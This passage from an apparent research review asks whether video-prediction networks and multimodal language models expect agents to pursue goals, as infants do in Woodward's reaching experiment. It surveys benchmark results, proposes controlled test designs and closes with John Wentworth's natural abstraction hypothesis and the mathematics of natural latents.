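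Xu and Cai measured the error only where a violation is visible, which raised the scores of some models and lowered those of others. A V-JEPA trained on SAYCam, a set of recordings from cameras worn by three young children, got about 80% of the continuity pairs right when the error covered the whole scene, but only 54% when it covered the relevant patches. Most of its apparent success therefore came from other parts of the scene. A much larger V-JEPA trained on internet video improved from about 68% to 73%, so averaging over the whole scene had hidden some of its ability.

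For another V-JEPA model, the two measures agreed 89% of the time after training, no more often than before it. So high agreement is not evidence that a model has learned where to be surprised.

In *The Flip Test*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave a stricter test to 11 models that generate video. Each test item is a pair of nearly identical pictures that should lead to opposite outcomes. For example, one picture shows a box just short of the point where it would tip off a table, and the other shows the same box just past that point. The model continues each picture as a video, and two vision-language models judge what happens in it. A pair counts as correct only if both videos show the right outcome, so random guessing would score 25%.

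The best generator scored 18.3%. On the simulated scenes, none scored above 5.3%. These scores are far below chance mainly because generators show the same outcome for both pictures in a pair, so one of the two is always wrong. They did this in 89% of the simulated pairs that the judges could read clearly.

Luo and colleagues then added pictures in which the box moved just as far without crossing the tipping point. The generators changed their predicted outcome about as often for these moves as for the ones that crossed it. When the team gave the best generator the correct outcome, its score rose to 73.7%, so it could usually draw the outcome but had failed to predict it. The pictures contained enough information to predict the outcome, since Gemini 4 Argon, answering in words, solved 87.3% of the real-world pairs, compared with 31.3% for the best generator. The poor results of multimodal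 models in early 2025 are therefore out of date as a general description of what these models can do.

These results are compatible with those of Garrido and colleagues. Luo and colleagues did not test V-JEPA, and detecting that an object has vanished takes far less precision than judging whether a box will tip. A model's measured surprise might also rise at the wrong outcome even if the model couldn't generate the right one. But the results do show that a model can produce convincing video without tracking the facts that determine what happens next, which in a scene with an agent include what the agent wants.

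### An agent with a goal, but no test of the goal

Garrido and colleagues, Xu and Cai, and Luo and colleagues all tested physics, but not goal attribution or the efficiency expectation. One principle they tested, that inanimate things don't change course by themselves, is relevant to animacy because people and animals do so constantly. A predictor that had learned this difference should show surprise when a rolling ball turns round, but not when a dog does. V-JEPA's expectation about the ball is weak at best. It scored 62.0% on GRASP's test of this principle, and all four V-JEPA models that Xu and Cai examined scored below 50% on a similar one.

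Maes and colleagues' network, LeWorldModel, is more relevant because it learned from scenes in which an agent has a goal. In one, TwoRoom, a red dot has to go through a single door to reach a target in another room. The network trained on 10,000 episodes in which a program moved the dot straight to the door and then to the target, with some random noise.

Maes and colleagues measured the network's surprise when the dot either changed colour or jumped to a random position halfway through an episode. The jump caused a clear spike in surprise, while the colour change had no significant effect. They reasonably conclude that the network is more sensitive to physical changes than to visual ones.

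This test doesn't depend on the dot's goal, because a jump to a random position would be just as surprising if the dot had been drifting aimlessly. A test of the goal would keep the motion physically plausible and change only the goal. For example, the dot could reach the open door, turn away and move smoothly into a corner.

LeWorldModel would probably not be surprised by that, because of what its predictor receives:

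predicted next description = predictor(current description, the agent's action)

If the dot moves left into the corner, the predictor receives the action "left" as input and correctly predicts a dot slightly further to the left. The network has to learn what an action does, but not which action the agent will choose. In TwoRoom it also receives only a single frame of history, so it has no record of where the dot was heading. Retraining it without the action input and with a longer history would make TwoRoom a usable test of the efficiency expectation.

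LeWorldModel does use goals when it controls an agent. Given a picture of the desired result, a planner tries out 300 sequences of actions, keeps the 30 whose predicted results are closest to the picture, and repeats the search around those. A form of inverse planning could use the same learned world model to infer which goal best explains the actions of an agent that somebody else controls. Maes and colleagues use the planner only for control.

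### Models trained on footage from children's cameras

Internet video differs a lot from what infants see. BabyView, which has about 868 hours of video from cameras worn on young children's heads, is a closer match. Such footage should contain plenty of evidence about agents. Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) note in *EgoBabyVLM* that earlier head-camera recordings showed infants' views shifting from faces to hands as they grew, and Woodward's experiment was about hands reaching for things.

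The physics results with this footage are mixed. Xu and Cai trained a V-JEPA on BabyView, and it scored near 50% on one benchmark and in the mid-50s on IntPhys. The footage may not be the cause, because one of the large V-JEPA models in the same comparison was several times bigger and processed about 276 million clips during training, compared with about 2.7 million for this one.

A different design did much better. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, trained a network on pairs of BabyView frames less than half a second apart. The network receives the whole first frame and a random tenth of the second frame, and predicts the rest. Because the first frame shows what everything looks like, the network needs the few patches from the second mainly to work out how things have moved.

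After training, the team extracts what the network has learned by making small changes to its input. To find the outline of a cup, for example, they shift one patch of the cup and see which other parts of the picture the network moves with it. With methods like this, the network judged which of two points was further away with over 90% accuracy, and it picked out objects as well as several systems trained on human labels. A version trained on 132 hours of video from a single child did about as well on most tasks.

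In one of the team's tests, a person's hand pushes, lifts or separates one or two objects, and the network predicts how they will look a moment later. A prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the true next frame than the first frame was. By this lenient measure, the network's accuracy approached 100% in almost every category.

The test gives the network the hand's new position, much as LeWorldModel receives the agent's action. It therefore measures whether the network can predict how a moving hand will affect a cup, not whether it can predict that the hand will go to the cup. Aw and colleagues also found parts of the network that consistently followed the hand when the network predicted how an object would move. They fairly describe the hand as the causal agent, but a falling rock can also cause movement, so this finding doesn't show that the network expects the hand to have a goal.

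Lin and colleagues set up a public challenge for models that learn from BabyView's video and speech together. Its tasks cover matching words and sentences to pictures, recognising and counting objects, judging depth, and grammar, but none concerns what a person is trying to do. The models the team trained on this footage performed near chance at connecting language with pictures. Lin and colleagues also cite the WAGIBench benchmark, in which even strong vision-language models could not reliably infer people's intentions from wearable-camera footage. However, those models learned mostly from other data and answered questions instead of predicting video.

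### Why success with physics may not carry over

A few neighbouring frames are enough to show that an object has vanished. V-JEPA did well on physics with a context of two frames, about a quarter of a second at the frame rate used for IntPhys. An agent's preference, however, shows only over a longer stretch. A model that keeps three or four seconds of video would have lost most of the reaches in Woodward's experiment by the time of the test.

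Goals also depend on history in a way that most physical principles don't. A cup vanishing is surprising whatever happened before, but a hand taking the bear is surprising only if that hand took something else earlier. Just before the test reach, the stage looks the same whether the hand previously took the bear or the ball. A predictor that has only those last frames must make the same prediction in both cases, so it would score 50% over a balanced set of trials however much it had learned about hands. The gravity and solidity tests on InfLevel-lab also depend on what was shown earlier, and V-JEPA showed no reliable gain on them.

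Training on short clips does little to make a predictor represent lasting preferences. If a clip starts with a hand already moving towards a cup, the hand's direction is enough to predict most of what follows. What the hand picked up a minute earlier isn't in the clip, so the predictor can't use it to reduce its error. Short clips might still teach a more limited expectation, such as that a reaching hand will stop at an object rather than in the empty space beside it.

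Uncertainty is another difficulty, because a hand hovering between two toys may reach for either, whereas a dropped cup can only fall. Aw and colleagues point out that their network makes a single prediction, so it produces a blur when the future is uncertain. Its error would then be about equally large whichever toy the hand reached for, unless the network had learned something that favours one of them.

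There are also reasons for optimism. V-JEPA did best when trained on instructional videos, which consist largely of people doing things on purpose. Earlier versions of the network recognised human activities well once researchers had trained a readout on labelled examples, so its descriptions must keep a good deal of information about what people are doing. Garrido and colleagues suggest that a version that predicts at several time scales might handle more complex interactions. They also suggest that a learner may have to act on objects itself to understand how they interact, which is close to Woodward's view of how infants come to understand reaching.

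### How to run the swapped-object test on a video predictor

The simplest approach would be to film Woodward's events with a real hand and real toys, since hands are common in the training footage. Two reaches, the swap and a third reach, at two seconds each, would take about eight seconds, or 32 frames at four frames a second. That is the longest window Garrido and colleagues used. Infants saw more reaches, but two would be enough to show the model which toy the hand takes.

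The main danger is path familiarity, because surprise at the hand's new path could hide a weaker expectation about the toy. To separate the two, one could show the same test clip after four different histories. Suppose that the hand always takes the bear on the left in the test clip. The surprise scores here are invented:

| What the hand did earlier | Toy in the test | Path in the test | Surprise |
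|---|---|---|---|
| Took the bear on the left | Same | Same | 0.50 |
| Took the bear on the right | Same | New | 0.54 |
| Took the ball on the left | New | Same | 0.53 |
| Took the ball on the right | New | New | 0.55 |

effect of a new toy = ((0.53 + 0.55) − (0.50 + 0.54)) / 2 = 0.02

effect of a new path = ((0.54 + 0.55) − (0.50 + 0.53)) / 2 = 0.03

The four conditions together show that the model expected the hand to take the same toy, but that its expectation about the path was stronger. This would still differ from the infants, for whom the toy outweighed the path. The middle two rows, which correspond to Woodward's test, would on their own suggest that the model had failed, because its surprise was higher for the new path to the same toy (0.54) than for the old path to the new toy (0.53). The frames of the test reach are identical in all four conditions, so their difficulty cannot explain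 the result, and any extra surprise caused by the swap cancels out. Measuring the error only around the hand, in the way that Xu and Cai did for physical events, would keep the background from obscuring such small differences.

A toy effect alone would not show that the model attributes goals, because the model might have learned only that the hand and the bear appear side by side, which would also make the hand next to something else unexpected. To test for this, one could use Woodward's control and repeat all four conditions with a rod about the same size as the arm. If the toy effect is just as large for the rod, the model has linked two things it saw together. A clearly larger effect for the hand would suggest that the model treats hands differently from rods, as the nine-month-olds did.

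Testing the efficiency expectation needs similar care, because inertia also predicts a straight path. One could film a person walking round a table to reach a chair, then remove the table and compare the same detour with a direct walk. In the usual control, the person initially makes the same detour without a table ever being there.

Researchers could also use animations, such as the clips from the Baby Intuitions Benchmark or films like Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel's from 1944, in which simple shapes appear to chase and bully each other. Animations give much better control over movement, but they look nothing like the training footage. If a model shows no expectation about a triangle's goal, it may have failed to represent the triangle as an object. Each animation would therefore need a physical violation in the same style, such as a triangle that vanishes or passes through a wall. If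 the model shows no surprise at that violation, its response to the animation isn't evidence about goals. To test chasing, researchers could compare a clip in which one disc pursues another with a clip in which the pursuer's path is mirrored. The speeds and turns would be the same, but only in the first clip would one disc's position help predict the other's movement.

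## Large multimodal models on infant-style tasks about agents

Large multimodal models take in pictures or video frames and answer in words, so researchers can ask them Woodward's question directly. For example, they can ask where a girl who went to a cake will go next, now that the cake and a bag have swapped places. Of eight models that Shify Treger and Shimon Ullman tested for a 2026 revision of their paper, two answered at least as well as adults and five did no better than guessing. But a right answer is hard to interpret, because these models have also learned from an enormous amount of text about what people want.

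### An answer instead of a surprise score

Researchers can measure V-JEPA's prediction error without giving it a question, but a multimodal model receives a question along with the pictures, and the question usually lists the possible answers. If the two answers differ only in which object a girl reaches for, the question gives the model the comparison that an infant would have to make unprompted.

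Many current models also write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, so their answers are conclusions that can draw on anything they have learned, including psychologists' findings. Infants don't go through anything like this before they look longer at one outcome.

A model's answers also don't show how confident it is. Treger and Ullman ran their models at a temperature of zero, which makes a model give its most probable answer, so a model that gives an option a 51% probability looks the same as one that gives it 99%. Some models also favour a particular position in the list of options. Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models*, found that changing a few characters in a prompt could change a model's responses.

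### What the models have already read

The simplest worry is that the training data contained the test itself. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues consider this extremely unlikely for their tests, because the correct answers and human responses are mostly in separate data files, which someone would have had to match to a small number of images. This is a good argument against memorised answers to particular pictures, and researchers can also avoid the problem by making new ones.

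Testing a model with new pictures doesn't rule out recall if its training text described the experiment. Psychologists have described Woodward's study for more than 25 years, usually along with its result. A model could recognise the set-up from the actor, the two objects and the swap in their positions, and then give the published answer.

Training on ordinary language is a more general problem, because a phrase such as "went back for her keys" already describes the goal as a thing and not a place. Treger and Ullman note that developers train large language models on up to trillions of tokens (words or parts of words), for example 15 trillion for Meta's Llama. No choice of test pictures can remove the influence of language. This makes it unfair to compare the models with infants in a way that it isn't with adults, because language has influenced adults too.

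### Eight models and 200 adults on Woodward's test

Treger and Ullman, whose labelled and unlabelled networks learned from icon pictures, made 200 short videos with similar icons. In half of them, an animate actor such as a girl or a dog enters from the bottom of the screen and goes to one of two objects. The screen turns grey, and then the objects reappear with their positions swapped. The observer chooses which of two pictures is more likely to come next, one with the actor at the same object as before or one with the actor in the same place as before.

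In the other 100 videos, a pendulum pushes an inanimate actor, such as a ball, towards one of the objects. The correct answer here is that the actor will go to the same place again. Each of 200 adults watched one video. The models received up to ten frames from each video, at two frames a second, and had to choose an answer and then explain it.

Treger and Ullman report accuracy for each kind of actor. The table shows the percentage of the time that each observer chose the same object. This equals the accuracy for animate actors and 100 minus the accuracy for inanimate actors. An observer who always followed the rule would score 100 for animate actors and 0 for inanimate actors, a difference of 100.

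| Observer | Same object, animate actor | Same object, inanimate actor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 75 | 19 | 56 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85 | 12 | 73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63 | 10 | 53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84 | 42 | 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37 | 6 | 31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53 | 50 | 3 |
| Qwen VL Max | 48 | 51 | −3 |
| GPT-4o | 35 | 40 | −5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 41 | 53 | −12 |

The bottom four models made about the same choices for both kinds of actor. Their differences were 12 points or less, which could easily be chance with 100 videos of each kind. GPT-4o mostly chose the old place whichever kind of actor was moving, much like BC-MLP on the Baby Intuitions Benchmark. The top four, the stronger or newer model from each of four companies, all treated the two kinds of actor differently.

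This is more favourable than Treger and Ullman's conclusion that the models recognised animate actors but did not use this to predict what the actors would do. Their conclusion fits the bottom four models well, Claude Opus 4.6 only in part, and Qwen 3.5 Plus not at all. Opus chose the same object for 37% of the animate actors, which is low, but for only 6% of the inanimate ones. It leans strongly towards the old place, but much less so when the actor is animate. Treger and Ullman also count six models with low scores for animate actors, which seems to be one too many, since their table shows five, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 63%.

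The difference may not be due to animacy, however, because the pendulum appears only with the inanimate actors. A model could predict that the pendulum will push the ball the same way again without using information about whether the ball is alive. Tests with a girl pushed by the pendulum and a ball that starts rolling by itself would separate the two explanations. In Luo and Baillargeon's study, the five-month-olds who watched a self-moving box had to rely on movement in this way.

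The adults are not a perfect standard either, since a quarter of them expected the animate actor to return to the old place. For the inanimate actor, 81% of adults chose the old place, whereas the infants in Woodward's control condition showed no clear expectation. Treger and Ullman say that this preference develops later. Qwen 3.5 Plus, with 88% correct on the inanimate videos, therefore resembles adults more than infants. Treger and Ullman also compare the models with infants, giving infants a score of about 75% for the animate condition. The infants' and models' scores are only loosely comparable, because the infants' score is based on looking times and the models' scores on choices between two pictures.

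All eight models are at least several months old, and the newer ones in the table did much better than the older ones. The low scores therefore describe the models tested, not what multimodal models can do now.

### Understanding what others want in everyday scenes

Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that built the tests with spinners, ran a much larger study, *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*. They tested 230 models on 1,503 questions about pictures and videos. The questions cover 12 abilities, including intentionality, the ability "to see what others want". Their example is understanding that someone who reaches for a cup wants to drink.

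To deal with models that favour a particular position, the team asked each question several times with the options in a different order and averaged the results. They also tried to write questions that a model could not answer from the text alone. These are some of the scores for intentionality and for perspective-taking, the ability to see what others see, in per cent:

| Observer | Intentionality | Perspective-taking |
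|---|---|---|
| People | 82.0 | 92.0 |
| OpenAI o1 | 87.5 | 55.2 |
| GPT-4o | 85.2 | 43.1 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 81.0 | 27.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.0 | 34.2 |
| InternVL3-78B-Instruct | 34.0 | 70.8 |
| QVQ-72B-Preview | 30.7 | 83.3 |

The best models, from 2024, did slightly better than people on intentionality. Three of the models also took Treger and Ullman's test, though perhaps in different versions. GPT-4o scored 85% on intentionality but chose the right object for only 35% of animate actors. Qwen-VL-Max scored 81% and 48%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 73% and 53%.

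The two tests probably require different things. A person who reaches for a cup usually wants to drink, and a model can know this from countless similar scenes and sentences. But it can't tell from general knowledge about girls whether this girl prefers the cake or the bag. It has to infer her preference from what she just did and apply it after the objects have moved. Only the second task requires goal attribution in the sense of Woodward's experiment, so a high score on the first is weak evidence that a model can attribute goals in this sense.

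In the bottom two rows of the table, the intentionality and perspective-taking scores appear to have been swapped for seven of the 30 models for which Li, Gao and colleagues list separate scores. Those seven scored between 24% and 35% on intentionality and between 55% and 83% on perspective-taking, while the other 23 scored between 52% and 88% on intentionality and between 25% and 55% on perspective-taking. Six of the seven reason before they answer, and the paper's text describes such models as close to the ceiling on intentionality, which doesn't fit their low scores. Until someone checks this, the low intentionality scores are not good evidence that those models fail to understand what people want.

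### Larger models and altered pictures

Li, Gao and colleagues sort abilities into the psychologist Jean Piaget's stages of child development and place intentionality in the last stage, which begins at around age 11 or 12. Woodward found that nine-month-olds are already sensitive to the goal of a person's reach, so Li, Gao and colleagues must mean a fuller understanding of why people act as they do.

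The team fitted a straight line to accuracy against model size for each ability. Larger models did better on the abilities from the last stage, which include intentionality. Accuracy rose significantly less on seven of the nine earlier abilities, and it fell on perspective-taking. Li, Gao and colleagues conclude that making models larger will not give them the basic knowledge that infants have.

The result could support the opposite conclusion for expectations about agents, because the most closely related ability is in the group that improved most with model size. But larger models have usually also learned from more text and better data, so size may not be the cause. The comparison covers only models from 2025 and earlier, so it can't show whether a later model of the same size would do better.

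To check whether models were using shortcuts, the team altered the pictures for 45 of the questions, keeping the wording the same, so that the opposite answer became correct. They call this *concept hacking*. A model that gets both versions right probably understands the concept, while one that gets only the original right may have answered from familiarity with similar pictures.

Most models scored above chance on both the original and the altered pictures. People did equally well on both, but almost no model did. GPT-4o, one of the best models overall, was among the models that did well on the originals but scored below chance on the altered pictures, so shortcuts were not limited to small or weak models.

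This is a useful control, but it provides little evidence about goals. The 45 pairs are spread over the benchmark's abilities, so each ability can have only a few, and the paper gives no separate result for intentionality. A fuller test could use pairs of everyday scenes in which the same action serves different goals. For example, a woman could reach for a cup of tea in one picture and for an empty cup beside an open dishwasher in the other, so that "She wants to drink" would be right only for the first.

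### Astronauts, helpers and hinderers

Schulze Buschoff and colleagues tested GPT-4V, Claude 3 Opus and three small open models (Fuyu, Otter and LLaMA-Adapter V2). These models are from an earlier generation, so the results are mainly of historical interest. Two of the tasks concern agents, and both use simple drawings.

The first task has 47 drawings of an astronaut who crosses different kinds of terrain to collect care packages. The models had to judge from the astronaut's path how hard each terrain was to cross and how rewarding each package was. Inverse planning uses the same reasoning, and of all the tasks here, this one comes closest to testing whether the models expect agents to act efficiently.

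The researchers compared the models' ratings with the average ratings of 90 people. A coefficient of zero means that a model's ratings are unrelated to people's, and a positive coefficient means that the two tend to rise together. The coefficients ranged from −0.24 to 0.16 for costs and from −0.02 to 0.39 for rewards, and the highest came from Claude 3 Opus. Even there, the relation accounted for at most 11% of the variation.

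In the second task, a red agent on a grid has ten steps to reach a star, and a blue agent pushes or pulls boxes to help or hinder it. The models rated whether the blue agent was trying to help. They also rated whether the red agent would have succeeded alone, which matters because an agent can only help by making success more likely. There were 24 drawings, and 50 people answered each question:

| Observer | Help or hinder | Success without the blue agent |
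|---|---|---|
| One person compared with the average | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Otter | 0.19 | −0.40 |
| Claude 3 Opus | −0.25 | 0.17 |

Schulze Buschoff and colleagues report a coefficient of 0.15 for GPT-4V on the second question. No model came close to the human figures on either question. Claude 3 Opus tended to rate the blue agent as more helpful when people thought it was hindering.

Limits on output length may have hurt the models' performance. To get a single number, the researchers limited GPT-4V to one token of output on these tasks and Claude 3 Opus to between three and six, so neither could write out its reasoning. It isn't clear how much this mattered. Li, Gao and colleagues found no significant difference between reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts on 10 of the 12 abilities they tested, but their questions rarely required several steps of inference from a drawn path.

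The models also did poorly on much simpler questions about the same drawings. Most had trouble counting the care packages. In the second task, GPT-4V and Claude 3 Opus always named the background colour correctly but often miscounted the boxes, although there were never more than three. A model that miscounts the boxes is unlikely to be able to judge whether somebody moved one out of the way.

### Poor perception or a missing concept

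A wrong answer about a goal can therefore have two very different causes. The model may have no expectation about the agent, or it may have the right expectation but be wrong about what the picture shows. The score depends on both:

P(correct) = P(registers the scene) × P(correct, if it does) + P(does not) × 1/2

Here the model guesses between two answers when it doesn't register the scene. If it registers the scene in 60% of trials and always applies the right expectation when it does, its score is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 80%. A model that registers every scene but applies the right expectation in only 80% of them gets the same score.

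*Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows how serious the perceptual problem can be. Its benchmark has 388 questions on basic visual skills, such as following a line, finding two identical shapes or counting stacked blocks, but none about agents or goals. In January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest score, 49.7%, followed by GPT-5.2 with 34.4%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%. The 16 adults who took the test averaged 94.1%. On a shorter version with 20 questions, most models scored below the average three-year-old.

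The models' trouble following lines matters most for tests about agents. On mazes, no model scored above 30%, while adults scored 95%. Chen and colleagues found that models often switch to another line at a crossing. In one example, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had to follow three tangled lines from pieces of rubbish to the right bins and mixed up two. A model that makes this mistake with an astronaut's path would misjudge the effort involved, even if it reasoned about effort perfectly. The low scores on the astronaut task therefore can't show that GPT-4V or Claude 3 Opus lacked the idea of effort.

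Perception matters less in Treger and Ullman's videos because they contain only a few large icons. GPT-5.2 scored 15% on the mazes but 84% with the animate actors. Chen and colleagues suggest that models lose fine detail because they turn pictures into something like a verbal description. A description such as "girl, at the cake, on the left" keeps almost everything that matters for Woodward's test. In a Heider and Simmel film, the important information is how the shapes move, and a description like this would leave out nearly all of it. Sampling at two frames a second would also miss much of the movement. Good scores with icons therefore give little reason to expect good scores with animated shapes.

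Even with icons, failing to see the swap could explain much of the gap between Claude Opus 4.6's scores, which were 37% for animate actors and 94% for inanimate ones. A model that misses the swap will expect the girl in her old place, as if the cake were still there. The same mistake doesn't lower its score with the ball, because the old place is the right answer.

Treger and Ullman asked the models to name an object from each video and, separately, to say whether the actors were animate. The answers don't show whether a model detected the swap. Researchers could easily also ask the models which object the girl reached and which one is on the left now. If Claude Opus 4.6 answered both correctly for the videos where it chose the old place, its mistake would come from what it expected the girl to do.

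### A concept of agents or a verbal rule

A model that succeeds might have a concept of an agent that it applies to anything that behaves like one, or it might turn the video into a short description and then recall a rule such as "people go back to the thing they want". Success on Treger and Ullman's videos doesn't show which method a model used. Both would give the right answer, because the word "girl" or "ball" in a description is enough to select the rule.

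The line between applying a rule and having a concept isn't sharp, since someone who can apply a rule to enough unfamiliar cases has something very like a concept. The question is how far a model's success extends beyond cases where familiar words reveal the answer.

Li, Gao and colleagues tried ten additions to their questions, including advice to think step by step and the promise of a tip. Most did not help, but a short description of the concept being tested raised average accuracy by more than 6%, the most of any addition. They suggest that the description helps a model retrieve information it has already learned, which fits the idea that models often don't apply what they have learned. But the description may just clarify the question. The increase is also averaged across all 12 abilities, so it doesn't show whether the description helped with intentionality.

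A better test would replace the girl and the ball with unfamiliar shapes that either move by themselves or are pushed, as in the tests with spinners. If a model still predicted that only the self-moving shape would follow the object, the names of familiar things could not explain its success.

Another approach is to change the experiment so that the published answer no longer applies. For example, a wall could block the girl's way to the bag at first, so that her going to the cake would be only weak evidence that she prefers it. After the wall is removed and the objects swap places, a model that understands why the original experiment works should be less confident than before that she will choose the cake, while a model that recalls the published result should be equally confident. The researchers would need to measure the model's confidence, perhaps by asking the question many times at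 a higher temperature.

Matched captions could show what the pictures contribute. The same model would answer once from the video and once from a written description of it, with four possible outcomes:

| From the video | From the caption | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | A verbal rule would be enough |
| Wrong | Right | The model knows the rule but misreads the video or doesn't apply the rule to it |
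| Right | Wrong | The model uses something in the video that the caption leaves out |
| Wrong | Wrong | The model lacks the expectation or doesn't apply it |

The captions would need careful wording, because "the girl went to the cake" already presents the cake as her goal, while "the girl moved to the upper left, where the cake was" leaves open whether she wanted the cake or the place.

Schulze Buschoff and colleagues cite a text-based test of theory of mind on which GPT-4 showed the same patterns of inference as people, though less reliably. When they tested GPT-4V, which accepts images, on drawings, its answers had almost no relation to people's judgements. The contrast between the two results resembles the second row of the table, but it is only suggestive because the tests asked different questions.

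Looking inside a model would give more direct evidence. Researchers could train a simple readout of the model's internal activity to identify which of two objects a person in a video is after, then test it on videos of moving shapes. If the readout still worked, the model would probably be representing goals the same way for both. They could then alter that part of the activity so that it indicated the other object and check whether the model's answer changed. Both tests require access to internal activity, which companies don't usually give for their leading models.

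Treger and Ullman cite a 2025 study in which Schiatti and colleagues found similarities between how people and models process videos of helping and hindering. Similar processing would not by itself show that a model represents a goal, since people and models might both attend to whatever is moving. Treger and Ullman propose training the visual part of a multimodal model on concepts that infants acquire early, such as animacy, and testing whether the model's predictions improve. If they improve while the language part stays unchanged, the model must already have encoded what agents do but recognised them poorly in its visual input.

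## What such results can show about whether "agent" is a natural abstraction

A model could pass Woodward's test and every variation on it even if "agent" is a peculiarly human concept, or fail even if most good predictors would arrive at the concept with better data. How much we can learn from a result depends on the exact form of the natural abstraction hypothesis.

### The hypothesis and its mathematics

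The alignment researcher John Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). The first is that for most physical systems, a short summary contains all the information that matters far away from the system. For example, to predict what a gearbox will do, one needs to know the angle of each gear but not the positions of its atoms. The second claim is that these summaries are the concepts people use, and the third is that a wide variety of learners will learn to use roughly the same ones. Wentworth applies the hypothesis to most human concepts, not all of them, so it could be true even if "agent" is not a natural abstraction.

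To test the third claim, he proposed training a predictor in a simulated world whose abstractions the experimenters already know, then looking for those abstractions inside the predictor. ToMnet's designers had done something similar in 2018. They knew each agent's favourite object and found that information in the network's character embeddings. But a result from one design in one kind of maze is little evidence of what a wide variety of learners would learn.

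The mathematics concerns latents, variables that a learner infers instead of observing directly, such as the bias of a die. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, call a latent natural over several pieces of data if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: for someone who knows the latent, the pieces carry no further information about one another.
- Redundancy: each piece is enough by itself to work out the latent.

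The temperature of a gas in equilibrium meets both conditions. One can estimate it from any sizeable portion of the gas, and once it is known, the details of one portion are almost no help in predicting those of another. An earlier post, *Natural Latents: The Math*, uses a weaker second condition, which requires only that one can still recover the latent after dropping any one piece. For example, any 999 of 1,000 rolls of a die give nearly the same estimate of its bias, although a single roll gives very little information about it. Both conditions need to hold only approximately.

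Wentworth and Lorell then consider two learners that make the same predictions about two pieces of data but may use very different latents. If the first learner's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent with which the second learner fully explains the connection between the pieces. Either piece alone reveals the first learner's latent, and the pieces share information only through the second learner's latent, so the second latent must determine the first. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only natural latents come with this guarantee.

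This theorem is about as close as anyone has come to proving that every good predictor must have a certain concept. However, it applies to ideal Bayesian learners, and it shows only that one could compute the first latent from the second, which may be difficult in practice. Wentworth and Lorell expect, but do not prove, that real systems with limited capacity will often represent natural latents, because these are the smallest summaries that keep everything relevant.

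### A goal as a natural latent

Suppose an agent prefers either a red or a blue object, with equal probability, and chooses its favourite 90% of the time. An observer watches eight trials, and the agent chooses red every time:

odds of "prefers red" against "prefers blue" = (0.9 / 0.1)⁸ = 9⁸, or about 43 million to 1

odds with any one trial dropped = 9⁷, or about 4.8 million to 1

The agent makes the same choice in all eight trials only 43% of the time. But even with one exception, the odds are 9⁶, or about 530,000, to 1, and without one of the seven usual choices they are still about 59,000 to 1. The observer is practically certain either way, so the preference meets the drop-one condition. It also meets the mediation condition exactly, because each choice depends only on the preference and chance.

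A single trial falls short of the stricter condition, that each piece of data must be enough by itself. It leaves the observer only 90% sure, which is 0.47 bits of uncertainty, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping the data into larger pieces. With two groups of four trials, each group leaves 0.08 bits on average. Their theorem adds the uncertainty from the two groups, so any other latent that explains the connection between them must determine the agent's favourite to within about 0.16 bits, roughly the uncertainty of someone who is 98% sure. With two groups of one trial each, the limit would be 0.94 bits, which guarantees almost nothing, so a preference needs repeated trials to count as a natural latent.

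Suppose that red was on the left in all eight trials. The odds of "prefers the left" against "prefers the right" are also 9⁸, or 9⁷ with one trial dropped, and "prefers the left" also meets the mediation condition. Over these trials, the object preference and the location preference contain the same information, and *Natural Latents: The Concepts* (2024) treats such latents as effectively the same. The theorem therefore guarantees that a learner with one of them also has the other. But if the objects swap places, a learner that generalises by object will predict a turn to the right, and one that generalises by location will predict a turn to the left. The guarantee doesn't extend to the swapped trial, because it covers only data on which the learners agree.

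More varied trials separate the two. If red is on the left in four trials and on the right in the other four, and the agent always takes red, then:

odds of "prefers red" against "prefers the left" = 0.9⁸ / (0.9⁴ × 0.1⁴) = 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1

Each trial with red on the right multiplies the odds by nine, while a trial with red on the left doesn't change them. The location also stops being a natural latent, since some groups of trials now suggest the left and others the right. The opening clips of the Baby Intuitions Benchmark's preference task contain no trials that separate object from location, so a thousand more such clips would not help distinguish the two.

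### From one agent's goal to the concept of an agent

A learner can represent what one agent wants without having a general concept of agents. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* uses dogs to illustrate two further levels. Whether an animal is a dog is a natural latent over its features, because its fur, bark or genome would each reveal it. The general properties of dogs are a natural latent over large groups of dogs, because any large group has about the same ones.

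Applied to agents, the first of these levels would mean that a learner could tell whether a shape is an agent from any of several kinds of evidence, such as its starting to move by itself, going round obstacles or returning to the same object. The second would mean that a learner could find out how agents behave from any large sample of them. Most tests of models concern only a particular agent's goal, and their designers have usually divided the data into trials and grouped the trials by agent. Wentworth and Lorell also assume that the learners agree on how to divide up the data, but working out how to divide up ordinary video is a large part of the problem.

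The mathematics of natural latents isn't finished for everyday concepts. One commenter on *Natural Latents: The Concepts* objects that arbitrary things can be natural latents, such as random green lines that one person copies from another's drawing. In a reply, Wentworth agrees that neither version of redundancy is quite right for a concept like "dog". The strict version would require people to recognise a dog from one atom, which nobody can do. The weaker version requires only that they still recognise it after losing one atom of evidence, when in fact they can lose far more. So showing that a goal is a natural latent over eight trials is only a small part of showing that "agent" is a natural abstraction.

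### The premises between a score and the hypothesis

An argument from model tests to the hypothesis needs at least five premises:

1. The model's score reflects an expectation about agents and not a shortcut.
2. The model acquired this expectation by predicting its data, without a label for agents, a built-in planner or human descriptions of what agents want.
3. The data resemble the world closely enough that other learners would encounter the same regularities.
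4. Learners with very different designs and data acquire the same expectation.
5. What they share is the human concept, which connects lasting goals with efficient action and excludes things that other things merely push around.

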